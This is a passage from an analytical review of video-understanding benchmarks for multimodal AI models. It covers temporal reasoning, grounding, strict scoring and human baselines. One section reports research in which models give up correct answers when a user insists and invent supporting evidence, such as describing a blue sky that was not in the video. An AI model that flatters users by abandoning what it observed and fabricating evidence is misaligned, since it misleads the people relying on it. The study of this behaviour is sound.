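The low temporal scores have more than one possible cause. A single frame can give away a strange colour, but a cut shows up only when the model compares frames, which these models do poorly even when nothing contradicts their expectations. Cuts are also normal in edited video, so a model may not consider one worth mentioning. (People did, 97% of the time.)

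The removed segment is better evidence that models report what they expect, because the step a model wrongly adds is the one that usually comes next. When the researchers asked for a summary instead of a choice between four options, Gemini's score fell from 70% to 38%, while the human score fell only from 82% to 78%. Gemini could often recognise the true sequence in a list, but when it wrote freely it tended to add the missing step. Models make similar errors on reversed videos. In one, a candle grows back as it burns, but a model described it as melting.

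Another model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the free-form answers and the summaries, and the researchers counted its "partly right" anomaly verdicts as right. The set of videos with a missing segment has only 100 items. Neither the grading nor the small set could account for the 40-point gap on summaries or the 66-point gap on temporal anomalies.

### Where the evidence gets lost

If a model describes a reversed clip of a melting candle as showing the candle melting, either the direction of time never reached the language model or the language model ignored it. REVEAL trained probes on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to tell forward clips from reversed ones. Their accuracy was 73.1% on the output of the vision encoder, 67.9% at the ninth layer of the language model and 51.4% at the eighteenth, where chance is 50%.

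Han and colleagues' probe on the same encoder stayed at chance, but it had no information about frame order, while the REVEAL probe received the frames in sequence. Both results are consistent with an encoder whose features record little movement but still let a later stage compare one frame with the next. The language model then loses much of the information that this comparison could provide. Because the REVEAL probes on the encoder and on the language model used different inputs, the fall between the ninth and eighteenth layers is the more reliable part of the result.

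Leading questions weaken the influence of the frames further. The researchers compared the model's next-word probabilities when it received a real video and random noise, using the same measure of distance that Xue and colleagues applied to reversed clips. The distance was 1.98 with a neutral question and 0.10 with a question that suggested the answer. So with a leading question, the model would have begun its answer in nearly the same way whether it had the video or noise. The researchers tested only one fairly small model, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

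### Two videos with the same background

Altered videos look odd, and that oddness could cause part of a model's failure. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, partly avoided this problem by generating pairs of ordinary-looking videos that differ only in the detail the question is about. Their benchmark, VidPair-Halluc, is one of those in the audit by Song and colleagues.

GPT-4.1 first wrote three-part stories, each with a blank in it. In one, for example, a woman is about to "choose" or "fold" a dress. An image generator drew the opening picture, an editing program changed the action or object while keeping the room the same, and a video generator turned each version into five-second clips, with every clip starting from the last frame of the one before. For questions about time, the team reversed the whole video. Reviewers removed pairs whose backgrounds no longer matched,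 leaving 1,000 pairs and 11,523 questions.

The yes-or-no score combines two strict measures: how often a model answers a question correctly for both videos in a pair, and how often it answers every question about a video correctly. The multiple-choice column uses only the second measure.

| | Yes-or-no questions, % | Multiple choice, % |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74.3 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.8 | 58.6 |
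| GPT-5.4 | 62.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 58.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.3 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.0 | 38.1 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that recent models have moved substantially closer to people, which is fair for yes-or-no questions. On those, the gap between Gemini's score and the human score shrank from 25 points to about 10 in one generation, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly answered "yes" almost as rarely as people did. On multiple choice, Gemini still scores 21 points below people.

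Despite this progress, these models may still fail to notice a missing segment or a shuffled scene. In the audit, a model given one frame did about as well on VidPair-Halluc as a model given 32, so the benchmark mostly measures whether a model reads the foreground correctly when the background doesn't help. Reading single pictures was already earlier models' strongest skill. The newer models have no published scores on the REVEAL tests, so nobody knows how far the temporal gap has closed.

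### Remembering a moment that someone cut out

People also report things they did not see. In 2011, the psychologists Strickland and Keil showed volunteers short films from which they had removed the decisive moment, such as a foot touching a ball. If the next shot showed the ball flying away, many volunteers later said they had seen the kick. If the next shot showed something unrelated, they made the mistake less often.

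Chakraborty and colleagues adapted this experiment in *Not Another Text Benchmark*, which also includes the frame-choosing task discussed earlier. They picked 20 home videos with a clear moment of contact or release, such as a shoe leaving a foot. Each video has one version with that moment and one without, and each version continues in three ways: with footage that implies the moment, with unrelated footage, or with its segments shuffled. The model receives one of these videos and a picture of the moment, and must say whether the picture appeared in the video.

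Ten models, including the 2026 model Kimi K2.6 at 58.3%, scored between 50% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. With 60 clips per model, guessing would score between 37% and 63% in 95% of tests, so none of the models clearly did better than chance. People scored 80% on a sample.

Two models with similar accuracy failed in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes to 83% of the pictures that had appeared and to 67% of those that had not. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 57% and 37%. Psychologists separate the ability to tell the two cases apart from the habit of saying yes with the measure

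d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a distance from the average on a bell curve. Gemini gets 0.95 − 0.44 = 0.51, and Qwen gets 0.18 − (−0.33) = 0.51. They were equally bad at the task, and Gemini was simply much readier to say yes.

A model that fills in missing events should make more false reports of a missing moment when the next shot implies it. Gemini showed this pattern only in part and Qwen not at all, and the sample is too small to settle the question. The experiment is better evidence that these models can't identify which frames they received than that they form false memories as people do.

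In another task from the same work, the model receives the first eight frames of a simulated tower of blocks and picks the next eight from four sets, one correct and the others reversed or scrambled. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.6%, people 80% and the other nine models between 17% and 42%. In most of its wrong answers, Gemini correctly predicted that the unstable tower would collapse, but then often mistook the true sequence for a scrambled one. Its knowledge of physics was good enough, but it failed to match that knowledge to the frames.

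### When the user insists

A user can supply an expectation too. For *GasVideo-1000*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy*, gathered 1,013 questions with clear visual answers from existing benchmarks. The model answers once. The user then denies the answer and asserts something false, either flatly, with a claim of expertise, or with a show of anger. The measure is the share of right answers that the model gives up:

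sycophancy rate = (right at first, wrong after the denial) / (right at first)

Gemini 3 Pro gave up 54.8% of its right answers, which cut its accuracy from 68.8% to 31.1%. Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, gave up 71.9%. LongVU, with only 7 billion parameters, gave up 28.7%, so larger models do not always keep more of their right answers. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL gave up right answers far more often on multiple-choice questions (73.9% and 91.4%) than when they had answered in their own words (36.1% and 55.2%).

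The models also invented evidence for the new answer. When asked about an athlete in an indoor arena, Qwen3-VL first pointed correctly to the hall. After the denial, it apologised and described a bright blue sky behind the athletes. In another case it said that poor light and motion blur had misled it the first time.

A system instruction to put the visible evidence before the user's claims cut the rate at which Gemini gave in to the user from 54.8% to 8.7%, but Qwen3-VL's rate fell only from 71.9% to 64.0%. Gemini could therefore already hold on to its answer, but by default it deferred to the user. Gemini yielded most to claimed authority and Qwen3-VL to flat denial and anger, while a neutral "Are you sure?" did less harm.

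The test includes no justified denials, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score, yet it would be useless to someone correcting a real mistake. The REVEAL test of false claims has a corresponding weakness because it includes no true claims for comparison. REVEAL acknowledges that a model could fail simply by agreeing with everything. Still, its comparison of models before and after instruction tuning suggests that training plays a part. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL rejected 37.8% of false claims before tuning and 29.1% after it.

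A question can also mislead by assuming something that never happened. If a user asks what the cook did with the garlic and there was no garlic, the model should say so. *MT-Video-Bench* (Pan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests this in conversations of five to eight turns. A grader checks each reply against five yes-or-no criteria, and the score is the share met. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% on unanswerable questions, its lowest result among six conversational skills, compared with 93.7% for summarising. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 scored 55.6%, and the best open-weight model, a version of Qwen3-VL, scored about 53%.

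These figures probably overstate how well the models perform, because Pan and colleagues supplied a correct history for every conversation. In real use a model builds on its own earlier replies, including the wrong ones.

### Right answer, wrong evidence

One way to test whether a model's answer is based on the video is to require grounding, which means pointing to the moment or place that supports the answer. *Know-Show* (Sugandhika, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 questions about 750 videos of everyday activities. A model that identifies who opened the fridge must also give a time when the person is opening it and draw a box around the person. It gets credit only if the answer, time and box are all right.

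The box counts if its overlap with a hand-drawn one is at least 0.25, where

overlap = area that both boxes share / area that either box covers

This is lenient, because two boxes of equal size pass even when one is shifted sideways by half its width, which gives an overlap of one third. For questions about time, the model must name the right action and place its start or end to within a few seconds. The table uses the two-second limit.

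| What the model must find | People, % | Gemini, % | Video-R1, % | GPT-4o, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person doing something | 82.0 | 20.1 | 20.8 | 10.6 |
| The object involved | 94.7 | 13.8 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Both the person and the object | 74.7 | 14.8 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| Both hands and the object | 79.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| An action and its time | 94.4 | 60.1 | 11.2 | 34.0 |

Sugandhika and colleagues call the Gemini model 3.1 Pro in their text but date it to 2025 in their tables, so the version is uncertain. Its low scores on people are a little suspicious. It gave the right moment 79% of the time but an acceptable box only 21.5% of the time, while Video-R1, with 7 billion parameters, drew an acceptable one 69.5% of the time. Some of that difference may come from how each model writes coordinates.

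Models that knew the order of events didn't always know when they happened. VideoChat2, an older model, named the right action in 98.5% of the questions about time, but its times were off by 43 seconds on average. On questions about hands in clips from worn cameras, the errors began with finding the right moment. Gemini gave a correct time for 7.2% of these questions, while people did so for all of them.

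A box proves little if the model misunderstood what was happening inside it. *EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a written description of each supporting event as well as its start and end times. It has 11,838 open-ended questions about 2,067 videos. A program matches the model's events to the reference events, counting a match only if the two overlap enough in time and have similar enough descriptions. The score is the F1 of these matches.

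Suppose the question is why the cook stopped chopping. The reference answer contains two events, the oil smoking and the cook turning to the stove. A model that lists three events, one of which matches, gets a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1/2 and a score of 0.4.

| | Answer at least partly right, % | Evidence score, % | Joint score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.0 | 56.3 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 46.0 | 10.6 | 6.8 |
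| EG-Reasoner, 7 billion parameters | 42.7 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus (Alibaba) | 40.6 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 28.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

The joint score requires a right answer and matching evidence on the same question. People are far from perfect on it, partly because the criterion for matching descriptions can be strict. When the team raised the required similarity from 0.5 to 0.75, the human evidence score fell from 84.6% to 47.7%. But GPT-5.6 Luna reached only 25.6% even at the looser setting, so differences in wording don't explain why it scores below people. The models received 64 frames per video, which may have made their timing somewhat less precise.

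Models can use the video to answer and still score low on evidence. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 28.0% to 4.4% without the video and to 2.0% with an unrelated one, so it was using the frames even though it failed to report which ones mattered.

The clearest count of right answers with wrong evidence comes from NExT-GQA, a version of NExT-QA in which annotators marked the moment that supports each answer. Huang and colleagues list these results:

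| Model, all with 7 billion parameters | Right answer, % | Right answer and right moment, % | Share of right answers with the wrong moment, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| EG-Reasoner | 78.7 | 23.3 | 70 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 75.6 | 20.7 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.7 | 11.1 | 85 |
| VideoChat-R1.5 | 77.9 | 9.1 | 88 |

Ranking the models by answers alone would put VideoChat-R1.5 ahead of VideoChat-R1, which finds the right moment more than twice as often.

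The team trained its own model, EG-Reasoner, by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-VL. Rewarding just the answer and its format raised the evidence score on the team's benchmark only slightly, from 3.3% to 4.2%. Rewarding the evidence too raised that score to 12.3% and the share of answers that were at least partly right from 36.2% to 42.7%.

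## How far are the best systems from people?

Two comparisons from 2026 disagree on whether people outperform the best systems. In April, Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Video-MME-v2* that human experts scored 90.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model they tested, scored 49.4. In October, Song and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using tools, correctly answered 79.3% of the questions in their Video-Index test, compared with 55.0% for human volunteers.

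GPT-6 Astra is newer and stronger than Gemini 3 Pro, which explains part of the reversal. But the difference between the models can't explain why people scored 91 on one test and 55 on the other. The two teams chose questions and scored answers differently, and they recruited different people.

### The successor to Video-MME

Many developers report scores on Video-MME, a 2024 benchmark of multiple-choice questions about many kinds of video. Top scores have little room left to rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 85% in 2025. Song and colleagues had AI judges classify a model's errors on the benchmark, and the judges attributed 7 of 42 errors to the question or the answer key, so even a perfect model would score below 100%.

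For Video-MME-v2, twelve annotators collected 800 videos, averaging 10.4 minutes, and wrote four questions about each, for a total of 3,200. Each question has eight options, so random guessing gets 12.5% right. Over 80% of the videos date from 2025 or later, and the team left out well-known films and television, so the videos are less likely to be in models' training data. Each question has at least one wrong option that fits part of the evidence but contradicts a detail. Fifty reviewers who had not written the questions checked them, and the team removed questions that Gemini 3 Pro could answer without the video.

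The audit by Song and colleagues shows what this achieved. They gave models 300 questions from each test, without sound:

| | Video-MME, % | Video-MME-v2, % |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 13 |
| Best model without the video | 56 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames | 70 | 36 |

The score with frames is 34 points lower on the new test, and the best score without the video is about 25 points lower. Having eight options instead of four lowers chance by 12.5 points, which accounts for about half of the drop without the video. The new test is harder to guess, but a model without the video still came within about five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames.

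The questions fall into three levels. Level 1 covers recognising, counting and matching sounds to pictures. Level 2 covers actions, order, changes and causes. Level 3 covers plots, social behaviour, lessons from tutorials and physical reasoning. All but the last column of this table use a strict scoring rule, explained below:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All | Plain accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
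| People | 94.8 | 91.1 | 87.9 | 90.7 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with sound | 64.0 | 50.0 | 40.6 | 49.4 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, frames only | 43.2 | 45.4 | 30.2 | 38.2 | 56.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, with subtitles | 54.4 | 47.0 | 34.1 | 43.3 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters, with subtitles | 50.3 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 39.1 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5, 50 frames and subtitles | 44.5 | 39.1 | 31.1 | 37.0 | 55.6 |

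Fu and colleagues' conclusion that errors at level 1 spread upwards and limit reasoning at level 3 is plausible, but the scores can't show it. Each group of questions belongs to one level, so nobody can trace a mistake from one level to the next, and the level 3 questions may be harder. When tested without sound, Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on level 2 than on level 1.

### How strict scoring widens a gap

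The four questions about a video form a group. Some groups test one skill from several sides, for instance the order of exercises in a fitness video and the order of movements within one exercise. If N of the four answers are right, the group scores

(N/4)²

Three right answers earn 56% of full credit and one earns 6%.

Other groups of questions follow a chain of reasoning. In a story where a character fakes their own death, the questions move from the signs of death to the details that don't fit, then to the purpose of the deception and finally to the conclusion. Only correct answers before the first mistake count, so a model that misses the third question gets no credit for the fourth.

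Suppose a person and a model each answer five groups that test one skill:

| | Right answers per group | Plain accuracy | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 19/20 = 95% | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5625)/5 = 91% |
| Model | 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 13/20 = 65% | (1 + 0.5625 + 0.5625 + 0.25 + 0.0625)/5 = 49% |

People lead Gemini 3 Pro by 28.8 points in plain accuracy, and the strict scoring rule widens that lead to 41.3 points.

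Fu and colleagues read the drop from plain accuracy to the strict score as a sign that models lack consistency. But random mistakes would produce the same drop. If a viewer gets each question right with probability p, independently of the others, the expected score on groups that test one skill is

p² + p(1 − p)/4

With the plain accuracies above, this gives 91.3 for people and 49.3 for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with their actual scores of 91.7 and 50.8 on these groups. The match is only approximate because the plain accuracies cover both kinds of group. Even so, the strict score looks like plain accuracy on a scale that widens gaps, so the 29-point gap in plain accuracy is fairer to compare with the gaps on other tests.

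### Thinking with and without subtitles

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, an option that developers call thinking. Fu and colleagues compared models with and without it and concluded that it helps when the model has subtitles and can hurt when it has only frames. These are some of the changes in the strict score, with 64 frames per video:

| Model | Change with subtitles | Change without subtitles |
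|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | +6.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | +5.8 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | +4.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | +1.5 | −0.6 |
| Kimi-VL, 16 billion | −3.3 | −3.3 |

The first half of the conclusion is well supported. Of twelve open-weight models with scores for both modes, eleven improved with subtitles, and ten gained more (or lost less) with subtitles than without. The evidence for harm is weaker. Without subtitles, eight models improved, one stayed the same and three got worse. Two of those three lost 0.6 points, which could be chance, and Kimi-VL lost just as much with subtitles.

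Fu and colleagues' explanation is that models still reason mostly from language. A simpler explanation may be enough. Subtitles supply more facts to reason about, and reasoning cannot recover a detail that the model misread in a frame.

### How Video-Index chose its questions

Song and colleagues built Video-Index from existing benchmark questions that small Qwen models had failed to answer through shortcuts. They began with 63,630 multiple-choice questions that the models answered incorrectly whether given the options alone, the question text, a single frame, 32 frames in order or 32 shuffled frames.

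For each question, they ranked how close each of the five attacks came to the answer compared with the same attack's results across the pool, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. The question's score was the highest of its five ranks, so a question with ranks of 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.20 and 0.02 scored 0.20. The 3,000 questions with the lowest scores became candidates, with no more than one per video. No question in the finished test scores above 0.23, so each attack did worse on every question than it did on about three quarters of the pool.

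Claude Opus 5 then sorted the candidates by the ability they require and checked the marked answers against the frames. It judged that the frames contradicted 614 of the 2,935 answers it checked (21%). The team kept the 210 hardest remaining questions in each of four groups: perception, time, space and physics, and reasoning and knowledge. The final set has 840 questions from 76 benchmarks, including 28 questions from Video-MME-v2.

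A model with fixed input received one frame per second, up to 512 frames, each with 224 pixels on the short side. The systems with tools worked on a computer that stored the video at two frames per second, and they could run programs to extract frames, arrange them in grids, and crop or enlarge them.

| | All, % | Without the video, % | Perception, % | Time, % | Space and physics, % | Reasoning and knowledge, % |
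|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, tools | 79.3 | 18.7 | 75.4 | 83.7 | 80.4 | 77.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, tools | 71.5 | 20.7 | 68.4 | 77.7 | 71.1 | 68.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, tools | 70.6 | 24.9 | 68.4 | 77.2 | 69.1 | 67.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed input | 56.8 | 21.3 | 62.4 | 56.2 | 46.7 | 61.9 |
| People | 55.0 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 56.0 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tools | 54.7 | 23.9 | 58.2 | 59.1 | 60.6 | 40.9 |
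| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tools | 22.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Molmo2, 8 billion parameters, fixed input | 19.0 | 4.8 | 20.0 | 16.2 | 17.1 | 22.9 |

Without the video, both people and the models in the table score below the 29.7% expected from random guessing. This is because the selection process removed questions whose wording points towards the right answer, so the most plausible-sounding option is wrong in many of those that remain. One of these questions uses the reversed clip of a butterfly's emergence. Claude Opus 5 with fixed input and all nine open-weight models chose the normal transformation, while GPT-6 Astra and both Claude models with tools chose the reversed one.

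The selection also makes the gap between open-weight and proprietary models look larger than it is. With fixed input, Claude Opus 5 beats Molmo2, the best open-weight model on the test, by 38 points. On a separate sample of 834 questions that Song and colleagues drew without filtering, the gap was eight points (66.7% to 58.8%). The filter kept the questions that small Qwen models had failed, and small open-weight models often make the same mistakes.

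### The rows do not cover the same questions

With fixed input, Claude Opus 5 answered 477 of the 840 questions correctly. Its score with tools is 13.8 points higher in the table, but Song and colleagues report a gain of 19.8 points on matched questions, so the two scores in the table can't come from the same set of questions.

The systems with tools were probably tested on only 738 of the 840 questions in this version of Video-Index. The overall and group scores of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with tools all fit a set of that size, which is exactly the number of questions this version shares with an earlier one. If Claude Opus 5 scored 19.8 points lower on those questions with fixed input than with tools, it answered 375 of them correctly, and must have answered all 102 of the others correctly too. The earlier version had limited how well the reference model could do,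 so the shared set probably lacks some of the easier questions, and the scores of the systems with tools might be a little higher on all 840.

The other rows seem to rest on far fewer questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores are consistent with about 265 questions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's with 40. The four group scores for people are all multiples of four, which is consistent with 25 questions per group, or 100 in total. With 100 questions, a score of 55% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. People are still clearly behind the three leading systems, but the margin is too wide to rank people against Gemini 3.1 Pro or against Claude Opus 5 with fixed input.

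### An answer key checked by a model

Keeping only the questions that defeat every attack also keeps questions with wrong answer keys, because attacks tend not to produce the wrong answer in the key. Song and colleagues had to check for such questions, and they did so with one of the models being evaluated.

Claude Opus 5 confirmed the answers to 533 of the 840 questions. The team kept another 88 because they use deliberately reversed clips, so the right answer follows from how the clip was made. The other 219 are about videos of a minute or longer, and Claude Opus 5 could neither confirm nor rule out their answers. Among the 840 hardest candidates before any checking, it judged that the frames contradicted 24% of the answers. If 24% of the 219 unconfirmed answers are also wrong, a careful viewer would be marked wrong on about 53 questions and lose about six points, which is much less than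 the 24-point gap between people and GPT-6 Astra.

The check may also favour some models. When Claude Opus 5 misread a video and the answer key was right, the question could be removed, so the test may contain fewer questions that Claude Opus 5 gets wrong. Models that misread videos in the same way would also benefit. GPT-6 Astra comes from a different company and still did best, so this advantage can't be the main reason for its lead.

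### One model on two tests

A third test, *DataVista* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), helps separate the effect of the model from the effect of the test. It has 961 videos that use charts to tell a story, such as news explainers about the economy, with a median length of about 5.6 minutes. Its 6,775 questions cover values in a chart, comparisons across several charts, and how the video builds its argument. Some questions have more than one right option, and an answer counts only if it includes all the right options and no others.

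| | Reading charts, % | Combining charts over time, % | Following the argument, % | All, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, whole video with sound | 97.1 | 89.0 | 86.8 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole video with sound | | | 59.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50 frames and subtitles | 81.8 | 71.5 | 57.9 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50 frames only | 78.9 | 66.4 | 55.1 | 68.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro trails people by 18 points on DataVista but matches them on Video-Index. Its score is 19 points lower on Video-Index, even though it had tools only there, while the human score is 37 points lower. The gap can therefore close because people score lower, as well as because a newer model scores higher.

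Xie and colleagues examined 120 wrong answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave with 50 frames. The model had misread the picture in 47.5% of them, in one case reading sales of the Nintendo Wii over three years as 45 million instead of about 20 million. It had reasoned badly in 42.5%, mostly by misjudging whether a fact supported a claim, and had misread the question in the remaining 10%.

Exact scoring counts a partly right answer as wrong, which greatly lowers scores on questions with several right options. When asked to pick the evidence for a video's central argument, five models chose exactly the right set 53.9% of the time on average. Their F1 score, which gives credit for each correct option, was 88.0%.

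### Where the human score comes from

Human baselines for video differ widely in who answered and under what conditions:

| Test | People, % | Who answered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME-v2 | 94.9 (plain accuracy) | Reviewers who had also checked the questions | Video with sound |
| DataVista | 91.7 | Six people, none on questions they had written or approved | Whole video with sound, two answers per question |
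| VSTAT | 90.5 | Team members and others who had not written the questions they answered | Unlimited replays, one answer |
| OmniVideoBench | 82.7 | Ten people, two of them music experts | No time limit |
| KilometerVision | 71.3 | Eighteen people | 337 of the 1,000 questions |
| Video-Index | 55.0 | Volunteers | Probably about 100 questions |

The benchmarks at the top of the table had several people check their questions. The 50 reviewers of Video-MME-v2 tried to remove ambiguous wording and then answered the questions themselves, so their score partly measures how well they had removed the ambiguity. DataVista's reviewers rejected 4.5% of the questions that reached them and revised another 15.4%. Video-Index used a model for the final check and selected questions without considering whether a person could find the answer. One of its questions uses five minutes of footage from someone wearing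 a camera around a furniture store, and asks how many price tags the wearer touched after closing a drawer. All the models missed the correct answer, four, and a volunteer could easily lose count too.

**Expertise.** The largest gap between people and GPT-6 Astra on Video-Index is in reasoning and knowledge, where people score 40.0% and the model scores 77.1%. On questions about time, the gap is 16 points. Questions that depend on specialist knowledge compare what one volunteer knows with what a model has learned from an enormous amount of text. OmniVideoBench avoided this problem by giving the questions that needed musical knowledge to musicians.

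**Voting.** Some baselines combine several people. If each of three people is right with probability q and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

On IntPhys 2, the majority answer of three people was correct 96.4% of the time. Three people who were each right about 89% of the time would produce that figure. Comparing a vote among people with a single answer from a model therefore raises the human score by about seven points. Voting can also favor the model, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro answered each question five times in a competition and the majority answer counted.

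People who watch a clip only once must rely on memory, which probably hurt their performance on the KilometerVision questions about revisited places. Replaying the clip removes that handicap if they have enough time. The three leading systems on Video-Index could reopen the video without limit. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 57 seconds per question, and Claude Opus 5 with tools took 205 seconds. In their main results, Song and colleagues describe the people only as volunteers, but the meaning of the human score depends on whether they could watch each video once or as often as they wanted.

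Agreement between people is a useful check on these comparisons. Two people gave exactly the same answer to 88.6% of the DataVista questions, so the questions were probably clear and the people attentive. If two careful viewers often disagreed on a test, a model's higher score would be weak evidence that it had understood the video better than they did.

### Sound, frames and tools

The gap also depends on what the model receives as input. Adding sound raised Gemini 3 Pro's plain accuracy on Video-MME-v2 from 56.8% to 66.1%, closing about a quarter of its gap with people. Song and colleagues left benchmarks that require sound out of Video-Index, which removes one of the areas in which people have done much better than models.

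More frames help some models and not others. With thinking on, going from 64 to 512 frames raised the largest Qwen3.5's strict score on Video-MME-v2 by 8.5 points but lowered the scores of two smaller versions, with 35 and 122 billion parameters, by nearly two points each. On DataVista, GPT-5 led with 8 or 16 frames, but Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 32 or 50. GPT-5 received only 50 frames per video on Video-MME-v2, about one every 12 seconds, so its score there understates what it could do with the whole video.

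Tools made the largest difference, adding 19.8 points for Claude Opus 5 on matched questions. Part of that gain probably came from better video input rather than from searching. The fixed input had 224 pixels on the short side, while the stored videos have up to 720 and up to twice as many frames, so a model with tools could work from sharper, more closely spaced frames. A fair test of search alone would give both versions frames of the same quality.

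The three leading systems also used their tools very differently. For a typical question, GPT-6 Astra produced 8 images, Claude Opus 5 produced 25 and Claude Fable 5.1 produced 79. GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate, but this doesn't show that extra images reduce accuracy, because a system may extract more of them when a question is hard. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 51.6% of the questions correctly in the quarter of its sessions with the most images and 85.4% in the quarter with the fewest.

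### Newer models and longer videos

The gap between people and the best systems available now is probably smaller than the published results on Video-MME-v2 and DataVista suggest, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since those tests. Fu and colleagues tested models that were current in early 2026, and the strongest model in DataVista is Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Video-Index, GPT-6 Astra scored 25 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro when both had tools. An improvement half that size on DataVista would close two thirds of the gap to people.

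The lead over people on Video-Index depends on length, however. These are the scores of the three leading systems on its shortest and longest videos:

| | Under 30 seconds, % | Over 10 minutes, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.4 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.2 | 46.6 |

On the long videos, both Claude models score below the 55.0% that people averaged over the whole test. People may also do worse on long videos, and the human sample is probably too small to split by length. On the same videos, GPT-6 Astra scores above the human average but still gets a third of the questions wrong.
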